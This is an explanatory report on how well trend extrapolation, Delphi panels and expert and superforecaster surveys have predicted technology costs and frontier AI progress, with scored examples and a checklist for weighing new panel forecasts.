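Take their example of solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the previous 33 years the logarithm of the cost had changed by an average of −0.10 a year, with a *K* of 0.15. The median forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is 0.82 × *e*^(−1.7), or about $0.15. The standard deviation of the error is

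$$\sqrt{0.15^2\left(17 + \frac{17^2}{33}\right)} \approx 0.76$$

This is too small, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond's correction for these runs raises it to about 1.03. The table shows what each figure implies, in 2013 dollars per watt.

| Forecast for 2030 | Simple formula | Corrected for runs |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Middle half of outcomes | $0.09–$0.25 | $0.07–$0.30 |
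| Two standard deviations either way | $0.03–$0.69 | $0.02–$1.18 |
| Chance that panels are no cheaper than in 2013 | 1% | 5% |

The range in the second row, unlike a Delphi panel's quartile range, is a forecast that the cost has a 50% chance of falling within it. Hindcasts can test whether such forecast ranges are about the right width.

By 2024, wholesale solar panels were selling for about 10 cents a watt outside the United States, already below the median forecast for 2030 but still within the wider range.

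Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few technologies had enough data to test this.

The test makes the method look more accurate than it is, for two reasons. Farmer and Lafond chose the size of the correction to match the errors they had observed, so some of the good fit was guaranteed. They also began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, but a forecaster at the start could not have known which ones to drop.

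### Experts and trends in the Pentagon's studies

Hindcasts show how well trend extrapolation works, but not whether experts would have done better. The best-known comparison, by Fye and colleagues, came from a project for the US Defense Department, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. New Space Economy's *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026) describes how analysts took forecasts from published documents, kept those that were specific enough to check, and searched for evidence of whether and when each event had happened. The first study had 310 verified forecasts.

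Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of the forecasts, including the type of technology and the place of origin. Only the forecasting method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Kott and Perconti give the success rates as 38–39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for 11 years or more.

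That fall is striking because the 30% window allows larger errors at longer horizons. But the 14% success rate does not apply to long-range forecasts in general. Mullins's later study for Open Philanthropy used the same window and found success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11–20 years and 37% beyond 20 years. The study's technology forecasts alone had a success rate of 37%. The two studies used different documents, which seems to have affected the results a great deal.

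A 2012 extension of the Pentagon project collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them. According to New Space Economy, forecasts based on numerical trends again did better than those based on opinion, and six of the eight methods beat random guessing. But the analysts could not use the forecasts' attributes to predict which ones would succeed.

In Fye and colleagues' study, expert methods were best at predicting whether events would eventually happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. These are separate tests, so the results are compatible. Suppose experts forecast that ten events would happen in 2000, and by 2011 eight have happened, but only two of them close to 2000. The experts would score 80% on whether the events happened and 20% on timing.

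A plausible explanation is that engineers often know which projects are technically sound, but the date also depends on money, regulation and customers. The experts may also have chosen easier events, since a trend forecast often names a precise level of performance, and a technology can improve a lot without reaching it.

Mullins's later figures do not support the idea that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen. The table leaves out a few extreme cases, as Mullins did for the statistical tests.

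| Result | Expert forecasts | Quantitative trends |
|---|---|---|
| Event happened within the window | 10 of 58 (17%) | 38 of 78 (49%) |
| Event happened at all | 19 of 58 (33%) | 52 of 78 (67%) |
| Average timing error, if it happened | 10 years | 5.4 years |

The trend forecasts did better on all three measures, and chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap in the first row (p = 0.0001). But almost all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, while the trend forecasts came from three documents about space, urban population and agriculture. The success rates of those three documents were 68%, 43% and 20%, so results varied more between documents using the same method than the averages did between methods. The growth of cities is also easier to forecast than the arrival of general immunisation. World population is a fairer comparison, and assuming a constant growth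 rate produced a better forecast than the 1964 panel did.

The events in the expert forecasts that did happen came about six years earlier than forecast, on average, which looks odd beside the Japanese record of excessive optimism. This average leaves out the 39 events that had not happened, many of which were overdue. Mullins also found that some of the RAND items seemed to exist already in 1964. For example, the panel expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942.

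### Energy costs

A fairer test compares expert and trend forecasts of the same quantity. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) did this for six energy technologies. It took earlier expert forecasts, made trend forecasts using only data that predated the expert ones, and compared both with actual costs in 2019. The trend forecasts came from four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws.

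Trend extrapolation did better than the experts overall. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a climate research centre involved in the work, reports that the trend medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The actual costs also fell within the trends' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges much more often than within the experts'. Well-calibrated ranges of this kind should contain about 90% of outcomes, so the experts had been overconfident.

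Both methods were too pessimistic about five of the six technologies, with median forecasts higher than the actual 2019 costs. Meng and colleagues think this is because government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are not independent. No forecast was for more than ten years ahead, and Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that trend extrapolation is generally more accurate than expert judgment.

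Wind experts later also underestimated how far costs would fall. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, compared its 2015 survey of wind experts with actual costs in 2019–20. Costs had fallen below even the low figures that the experts gave only a 10% chance. Extrapolating the long-term trend would also have underestimated the fall, because the learning rate for onshore wind over the previous five years was 35–46%, two to four times the historical rate.

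More elaborate models are not necessarily better. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022) finds that most energy-economy models had underestimated how fast renewable energy would spread and overestimated its cost. The good results came from simple trends that researchers had tested on past data, not from computer models in general.

These energy studies used expert elicitation rather than Delphi panels. In an elicitation, specialists usually give low, middle and high estimates without rounds of feedback. Feedback might have helped if a few well-informed experts had expected much lower costs and persuaded the rest, but probably not if most of the group were similarly pessimistic.

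The finding about overconfidence probably applies to Delphi too, because feedback tends to narrow the spread of answers much more than it improves the median. A Delphi panel on energy costs could therefore look more certain than the separate estimates without being much more accurate.

Trend extrapolation is less likely to succeed on many of the questions put to Delphi panels. The successful extrapolations used years of cost data, while a Delphi panel often has to estimate when something that nobody has built will first appear.

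### When a trend helps the experts

Experts can use trends too. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* checks 100 forecasts from 1967 and suggests how much this can help. The forecasts came from *The Year 2000*, a book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Eight judges rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (a baffling failure) (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better.

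About 45% of the forecasts passed. The rate was about 80% for computers and communications and no higher than 50% in any of the other eight fields. Three of the four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The four worst-rated included two on human hibernation and one on using nuclear explosives for mining.

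Albright credits the steady trend in computing, but a forecaster cannot predict offices full of computers from a cost trend alone. The forecaster also has to work out what people would do with cheap computers. Kahn and Wiener could do this well because they had a reliable trend to start from.

Defence was among the weaker fields, although Kahn was one of the best-known nuclear strategists of the time. The fourth of the worst-rated forecasts was for an inexpensive and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence, which the 1964 RAND panel had also expected. Expertise in this field did not make up for the lack of a steady trend in cost or performance.

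The 80% figure is a limited measure of skill. The forecasts only had to come true by 2000, so the figure is a weak test of timing, and there is no baseline for how many an ordinary engineer would have got right. Kahn and Wiener were also overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind their list, and Muehlhauser thinks they expected about that share to come true.

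### Where trends fail and what a panel can add

The most basic problem for trend extrapolation is a lack of data. Experts are often the only source of forecasts for an emerging technology, but that does not make their forecasts accurate. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) notes that experts are poor at estimating future costs directly, especially for new technologies. It recommends a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024, in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much engineers have to customise it for each site. Researchers then use the ratings to choose a range of learning rates from older technologies with similar features.

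Sievert and colleagues used expert ratings of technologies' observable features to project costs for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power. The projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. The result is promising, but the experts may have known the histories of these familiar technologies, and wide ranges overlap with actual costs more easily. A Delphi panel could supply the same kind of ratings, with engineers judging things they can observe now instead of guessing a price in 2045.

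Forecasters also cannot tell from a trend in one product that another will replace it. Extending the price trend for photographic film, for example, would not have revealed that digital cameras were coming. A panel that includes people working on the rival technology might notice it early, but the record is mixed. The 1964 weapons panel listed neither stealth aircraft nor satellite navigation.

Trends can also run into physical limits. Processor clock speeds rose about a hundredfold between 1990 and 2004, then stalled at a few gigahertz because faster chips ran too hot. Chip engineers understood the heat problem better than anyone extrapolating the trend, but Intel had still expected to reach 10 gigahertz. A panel is therefore more useful if it is asked to name the likely limits and explain how engineers might get round them, as well as to give a date.

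Economic limits can be just as hard for experts to see. Over the decades that Farmer and Lafond examined, the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States roughly doubled or tripled, and expert forecasts were consistently too low by a factor of about three. A simple trend would at least have shown that costs were rising.

Even a reliable trend may measure the wrong thing. Television prices fell while the sets became much better, so the price alone understates the progress. The price of solar panels overstates how fast solar electricity is getting cheaper, because the rest of the installation has not become cheaper as quickly. AI test scores also overstate progress when they rise faster than usefulness at work. A Delphi panel can help by deciding what users need and which measurement comes closest to it.

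Forecasters who extrapolate a trend also have to choose where it begins. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that around 2010, launch costs began falling faster with each doubling of cumulative payload. A forecaster who uses all the data since Sputnik will expect slower progress than one who uses only the data since 2010. Experts may know whether the cause of a change, such as reusable rockets, is likely to last.

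It is less clear that experts should adjust the forecast themselves. Mullins cites a 1983 study by Carbone and colleagues in which experts made quantitative forecasts less accurate by revising them. But New Space Economy reports that CSET, the Georgetown research group, considers combinations of data and human judgement generally more successful. Farmer and Lafond also recommend using both, side by side. This suits a Delphi, because publishing the plain extrapolation next to the panel's median lets people check later whether the experts improved on it.

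## The record of expert panels on frontier AI

The record of forecasts about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is short but fairly clear. Experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated how fast the models would improve on measurable tests. Hardly any of this evidence comes from Delphi panels, because most Delphi panels on AI have not made forecasts that can be scored.

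### Four kinds of exercise

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Alon and colleagues of 13 Delphi studies of AI from 2014 to 2024. Nobody seems to have published an accuracy score for any of the 13. Most Delphis on AI deal with its uses in one sector, such as healthcare, education or manufacturing, according to *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025).

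Ojanen and colleagues ran a Delphi on European AI policy in 2024. They invited 203 experts, of whom 29 took part and 12 answered both rounds. The experts rated statements, such as that the EU would set up citizen panels on AI, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". That statement has no date and "likely" has no numerical probability attached, so the forecast can't be scored. The experts rated the policies they most wanted as less probable, which is the reverse of the wishful thinking that organisers usually worry about.

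Other recent Delphi panels rank risks or ideas instead of predicting dates. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged which AI risks were most severe. For a UK government study of AI and skills, the polling company Ipsos held 22 long interviews and then had experts assess and rank the ideas that came up.

One-round surveys of AI researchers are better known. Since 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will pass various milestones. The respondents don't see one another's answers, and they earn nothing extra for being right.

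The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came closer to a Delphi. In *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 answering questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They first forecast alone, then discussed their answers in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage, but unlike Delphi panellists they argued with one another directly. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

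The same institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It sends monthly surveys to computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The organisers decide in advance how each question will be settled and pay more for accurate answers. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first surveys.

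LEAP members forecast separately but can look up the group's published results, and the organisers plan to repeat old questions. A repeated question works like a slow second Delphi round, but months of news come between the two answers, so nobody can tell how much of a change is due to seeing the group's results.

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to four AI results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* For the standard tests MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, these are the probabilities of the scores that models actually reached.

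| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But all four results depend on the rapid improvement of large language models, so the errors are not independent.

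The experts may have done better than the superforecasters on AI because they expected faster progress, rather than because they knew more. They also expected faster progress on the tournament's climate technology questions, but did worse there. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

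The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, as the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports. Both easily beat educated members of the public. In both groups, the typical individual failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

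The worst AI forecasts may have been those of spending on the largest training run. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts of this spending with trends measured by the research group Epoch AI.

| Source | Starting cost | Yearly growth | Cost after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | $35 million | 6.4–11% | $57–81 million |
| Tournament experts | $60 million | 5.7–19.5% | $93–250 million |
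| Epoch AI's trends | $60 million | 34–91.4% | $620 million–$10.8 billion |

The last column compounds the growth rates. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, though he may have been counting more than the final run. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so the superforecasters' figure for eight years ahead had probably been exceeded before the tournament closed. The experts started with much higher forecasts but lowered them after discussion, which made them less accurate on this question.

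The median expert in the tournament put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run danger to trust. So far it hasn't, because participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

### Milestones and moving dates

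The forecast dates for some milestones in the first researcher survey, in 2016, have also passed. The median respondent expected AI to translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person by 2024 and to write good high-school essays by 2026. Chatbots could do both by about 2023. The respondents also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could do this by then. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, by about 2050. In late 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student had scored 90.

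These examples are too few to give a hit rate, but they suggest that the researchers misjudged which tasks were hard. AI met the mathematics milestone about 25 years earlier than they predicted and missed their predicted date for a household chore.

When newspapers cite these surveys, they usually quote the median date for human-level AI. The definitions in the table vary, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

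| Who answered | Year asked | What had to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | Same | 2060 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | One system passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test | 2060 |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Same | 2046 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
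| LEAP experts | 2026 | Most LEAP panellists agree that such AI exists | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 2026 | Same | 2047 |

The tournament dates come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* and the LEAP dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The LEAP medians are earlier than unconditional medians would be, because panellists gave a year on the assumption that the event happens before 2100. The median expert thought that 80% likely, so the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is about halfway between the experts' conditional 50% year, 2050, and their 75% year, 2065, or roughly 2057.

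The researchers' median forecast moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years, to 2047, between 2022 and 2023. Either the researchers had been slow to take in six years of progress, or they overreacted to ChatGPT, or different people replied. The medians alone aren't enough to tell which. None of the forecast dates has arrived, so the shift isn't evidence that the newer forecast is better. If anything, it is evidence against the older one, because a well-founded forecast of an event nearly 40 years away should rarely move so far in a year.

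Sarma and colleagues find it reassuring that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models have all moved to earlier dates. But the people who produce these forecasts read about the same new models, so some agreement is expected. Forecasters have also reversed direction, moving their dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026). A forecaster who expects such a shift should already have included it in the forecast.

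The wording of the question affects the forecasts more than a year of news does. The researchers surveyed also gave a date for "full automation of labor", which moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 one. The later survey's date is still 69 years after its date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply. Sarma and colleagues partly attribute the gap to the need for businesses to adopt the machines. However, Grace and colleagues told respondents to both questions to "think feasibility, not adoption". Under that instruction the two events are nearly the same, so the gap mostly reflects whether respondents were thinking about tasks or about whole occupations.

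### Odds on a Millennium Prize problem

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each.

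Fourteen months earlier, in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts had estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the problems or substantially assist in solving it. Their median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Estimates for 2030 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less. Those who gave low figures argued that the problems needed deep new concepts that the current kind of AI could not supply.

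The proof does not yet settle the question, because a solution counts only when the Clay institute recognises it. The institute does so only after the solution has been published, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the superforecaster, Dan Mayland, cut his forecast for 2027 to 2% after reading these rules, because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

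The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no", and the experts' 10% forecast will receive an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even though AI helped to prove the hypothesis more than a year before the deadline. The score for the 2030 forecast depends on how quickly a prize committee acts.

| If the Clay institute recognises the proof | Median expert's score for 2030 (20%) | Mayland's score for 2030 (40%) |
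|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Later | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The institute took more than seven years to recognise the solution of the Poincaré conjecture, the only earlier one, so the case in the second row is quite possible. In that case, the less accurate view of AI would look like the better forecast.

Experts who knew the two-year rule had little reason to give 10% for 2027. Many of them were probably answering the simpler question of whether AI would help find a proof by then. If so, they gave about a 10% chance to something that happened within 14 months, an underestimate similar to the one for the Mathematical Olympiad.

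Open forecasting sites were somewhat more optimistic, but their questions differed. In late 2025, 230 people on Metaculus gave a 38% chance to *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), had 14 forecasters and a median of December 2033. The Riemann proof may not count for the second question, which requires the AI to operate independently. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026).

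### Software tasks and other trends

The best-known trend in AI capability is in the length of software tasks that models can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times human experts on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a given rate. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds at about 80% of tasks that take an expert three hours.

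In April and May 2026, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 1.2 doublings. Spread over the remaining 8.4 months of the year, that is one doubling about every seven months. Seven months is also the doubling time that METR had reported in early 2025 for the years since 2019, using a 50% success rate. But progress had sped up since. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. At that pace the horizon would reach

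$$1.5 \times 2^{8.4/3.5} \approx 7.9 \text{ hours}$$

by the end of 2026. The experts didn't expect eight hours until 2030, and the superforecasters not until 2028. Both groups seem to have assumed that the recent pace would not last.

Someone extrapolating the older trend would also have been wrong, because a doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while a doubling every 3.5 months multiplies it by 11. Even people who follow the measurements closely have underestimated progress. In January 2026 a forecaster who works at METR published predictions for the year. By the next month the software forecasts already seemed "much too conservative", according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). The same forecaster had predicted that AI without special help would still be worse than a typical ten-year-old at games like Pokémon. *Hurtling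 through 2026* (2026) treats that prediction as already wrong, because a model finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours in June.

Forecasts one year ahead have been more accurate. The newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the best AI scores on five tests at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the actual scores. "Later update" means the score after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it did around the time the survey opened.

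| Test | Starting score | Later update | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

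The forecasters were nearly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. Their miss on SWE-Bench is a warning about extrapolating test scores, which have to flatten as they approach 100%. Some respondents expected the test to be almost solved within the year because they reasoned that scores rise quickly through the middle of the curve. The Cybench miss had more to do with expectations about AI companies, which many respondents thought would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

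Turning a trend into a date for human-level AI adds more guesswork. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses METR's horizons to estimate when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The project has to judge what horizon that would take, because past data can't settle it. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier, after some members had moved theirs later the year before.

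### Money, jobs and harm

The few results so far on forecasts of AI use are mixed. One revenue forecast was far too low, although such forecasts might be expected to run too high because companies and customers take time to change. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025. It reached $30.4 billion, nearly five times the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion. Part of the error came from an old starting figure in the survey, but tripling the correct one would still have given only $19.2 billion.

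These respondents expected unusually fast progress in AI, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. If even they underestimated revenue, a more typical panel would probably have underestimated it by more.

But the forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and the actual share was about 0.6%.

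The survey's questions on harm asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have a Brier score of (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Epoch AI thinks the respondents underestimated how much the models could help a beginner with biology, and mentions another study in which superforecasters and biologists made the same mistake. However, OpenAI sets these ratings itself, and a higher rating does not mean that an attack has occurred.

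Most of LEAP's questions about daily life are not due yet. Self-driving cars provided about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027 and 20% in 2030, so the share would have to triple every year until 2027 and then grow by only about 40% a year. Mayland expected 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, a doubling every year. The 2027 result will be one of the first good tests of whether experts expect AI to spread faster than it does. Mayland thinks they pay too little attention to regulators and to the work of expanding from one city to the next.

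Superforecasters are usually less optimistic than the experts, but they expect AI-discovered products to make up 45% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

Forecasts about jobs have the thinnest record. LEAP has asked about hiring at technology companies and about the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The median forecast for that share in 2030 is 18%. Even if that forecast proves right, it will provide little information about unemployment, because workers who use AI still have jobs.

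### Who answers, and what they are asked

Most people these projects approach don't reply. LEAP's organisers listed about 4,000 experts, of whom 280 (7%) had completed a survey by their first report. The rate among people in the AI industry was 3.5%. In the tournament, only nine AI specialists gave a date for advanced AI. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media, which explains why so many of its respondents were junior and worried about catastrophe.

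Murphy and colleagues reply that they reweighted LEAP's answers to match the experts on the original list, and that the main results hardly changed. Reweighting can correct for differences they observed, such as a person's field, but not for ones they didn't. For example, people who find AI exciting or frightening may be more willing to spend 44 minutes a month on the panel.

Conflicts of interest could push forecasts in either direction. Staff at AI companies gain when investors expect rapid progress, and researchers who study AI's dangers gain when funders take those dangers seriously. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, helped to pay for LEAP. The best argument against such bias is that LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same answers, although their interests differ. The heads of the leading AI companies, however,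 have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, decades before LEAP's median. They have an obvious motive to predict this, but that alone is not enough reason to dismiss their forecasts, because the panels have tended to underestimate AI.

Background figures can influence answers too, as false membership numbers did in McGregor's 1938 experiment. LEAP told its panellists that generative AI assisted 2% of US working hours. The economists who made that estimate later revised it, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% is nine times the figure the panel saw but only about four times the revised one. Panellists who reached their forecasts by multiplying the background figure would have given a much higher answer had they seen the newer one.

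LEAP's first report misstated the panel's most quoted result as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) pointed out that the panellists had estimated what percentage of LEAP members would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. If every panellist were certain that 23% of members would choose it, the report would give a 23% chance, even though every panellist was sure that most members would choose something else. The institute later corrected the wording.

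Readers also objected to the choice of scenarios. In the discussion of titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, one argued that even the slowest of the three assumed more progress than many forecasters expected, so panellists who expected less had no option that matched their view. They could still pick "slow" as the closest match, and the capability results of 2026 make that scenario look less ambitious than it did. But the objection is partly fair, because people infer from a list of scenarios what range of answers the organisers consider reasonable. Neither problem affects LEAP's numerical questions, such as the length of software tasks, because their outcomes don't depend on the panel's opinion.

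## How to weigh a new expert-consensus forecast

A reader can check a new panel report in six steps. The order matters because a report that fails an early check may leave nothing to test in the later ones.

1. Does the report make a dated claim that someone could test?
2. Who answered, who dropped out, and what did they stand to gain?
3. Did the organisers publish the first-round answers and the minority's reasons?
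4. Do the experts agree about what will happen, or only about what is important?
5. How accurate have panels been in this field and at this horizon?
6. What do a trend, a prediction market or scored forecasters suggest?

### Reading the report

"AI will transform warfare" fails the first check, and no weighting method can turn it into a probability. Phrases like "very unlikely" are only a little better. In a chapter of Sutherland's *Transforming Conservation* (2022), a handbook on evidence and decisions, specialists in expert judgement warn that "very unlikely" could mean 10% or 30%. They add that vague wording lets experts mix their values into a factual answer, for example by overstating a risk to be safe.

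The reader should also find the exact wording of the question the experts saw, because a summary may change its meaning, as happened with the 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. Good Judgment later argued, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), that the organisers' blog post differed greatly from LEAP's full report on when AI would beat superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a clear interest in the answer, but anyone can check its complaint against the full report.

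Job titles should count for little. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 predictions from 284 people who made such judgements for a living. According to Sutherland's handbook, these experts did barely better than chance. Age, years of experience and colleagues' recommendations are also poor guides to who will judge uncertain questions well. A record of scored forecasts should count for far more. If most of the panel has a stake in the answer, the reader can check whether members with the opposite interest gave similar dates.

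Dropouts can move a median even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five experts answer 2030, 2032, 2035, 2045 and 2050. The median is 2035, but it falls to 2032 if the two who gave the latest dates leave. Organisers can guard against this by also reporting the median for people who answered every round, but sometimes nobody did. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), a study of inflation surveys, had no forecaster in its sample who took part in every quarter.

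If the organisers published only the final range, the reader should assume it is too narrow, because feedback reduces disagreement much faster than it reduces error. Even the first-round range shows only how much the experts differ, not how unsure each one is. In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found that each of these accounted for roughly half the variation in forecasts. If variation here means variance, a range based only on best guesses should be about 1.4 times as wide (the square root of two) to cover both.

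The median can also hide a large minority. LEAP's median forecasts for AI progress are low, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expect models to score at least 60% on a very hard coding test by 2030. Pressure to agree can also suppress a correct minority view. Sutherland's handbook describes an experiment by Postmes and colleagues in which participants had to pick the best job candidate. Before discussion, 11% chose correctly. Afterwards, 67% did in groups that had first practised criticism, and 22% did in groups that had first practised reaching a consensus.

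Experts can agree that something matters without expecting it to happen. If 90% of a panel call drone swarms a critical issue, the reader learns that the panel thinks they deserve attention, but gets no probability estimate.

The panel's likely error depends on the field. About a quarter of Japan's transport forecasts were accurate, for example, while AI experts have mostly expected slower progress than occurred. The forecast's horizon is a less certain guide, since accuracy fell sharply at longer horizons in one large study but not in another. If the field has no record, the reader can use one from a similar field, but should then correct the forecast by less.

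### Combining the estimates

Suppose a panel's median date for self-driving lorries to carry a tenth of a country's freight is 2040. That implies a 50% chance by 2040. A trend gives 30%, and forecasters with good records give 20%. One way to combine these figures is to average their log-odds, which are the natural logarithms of the odds:

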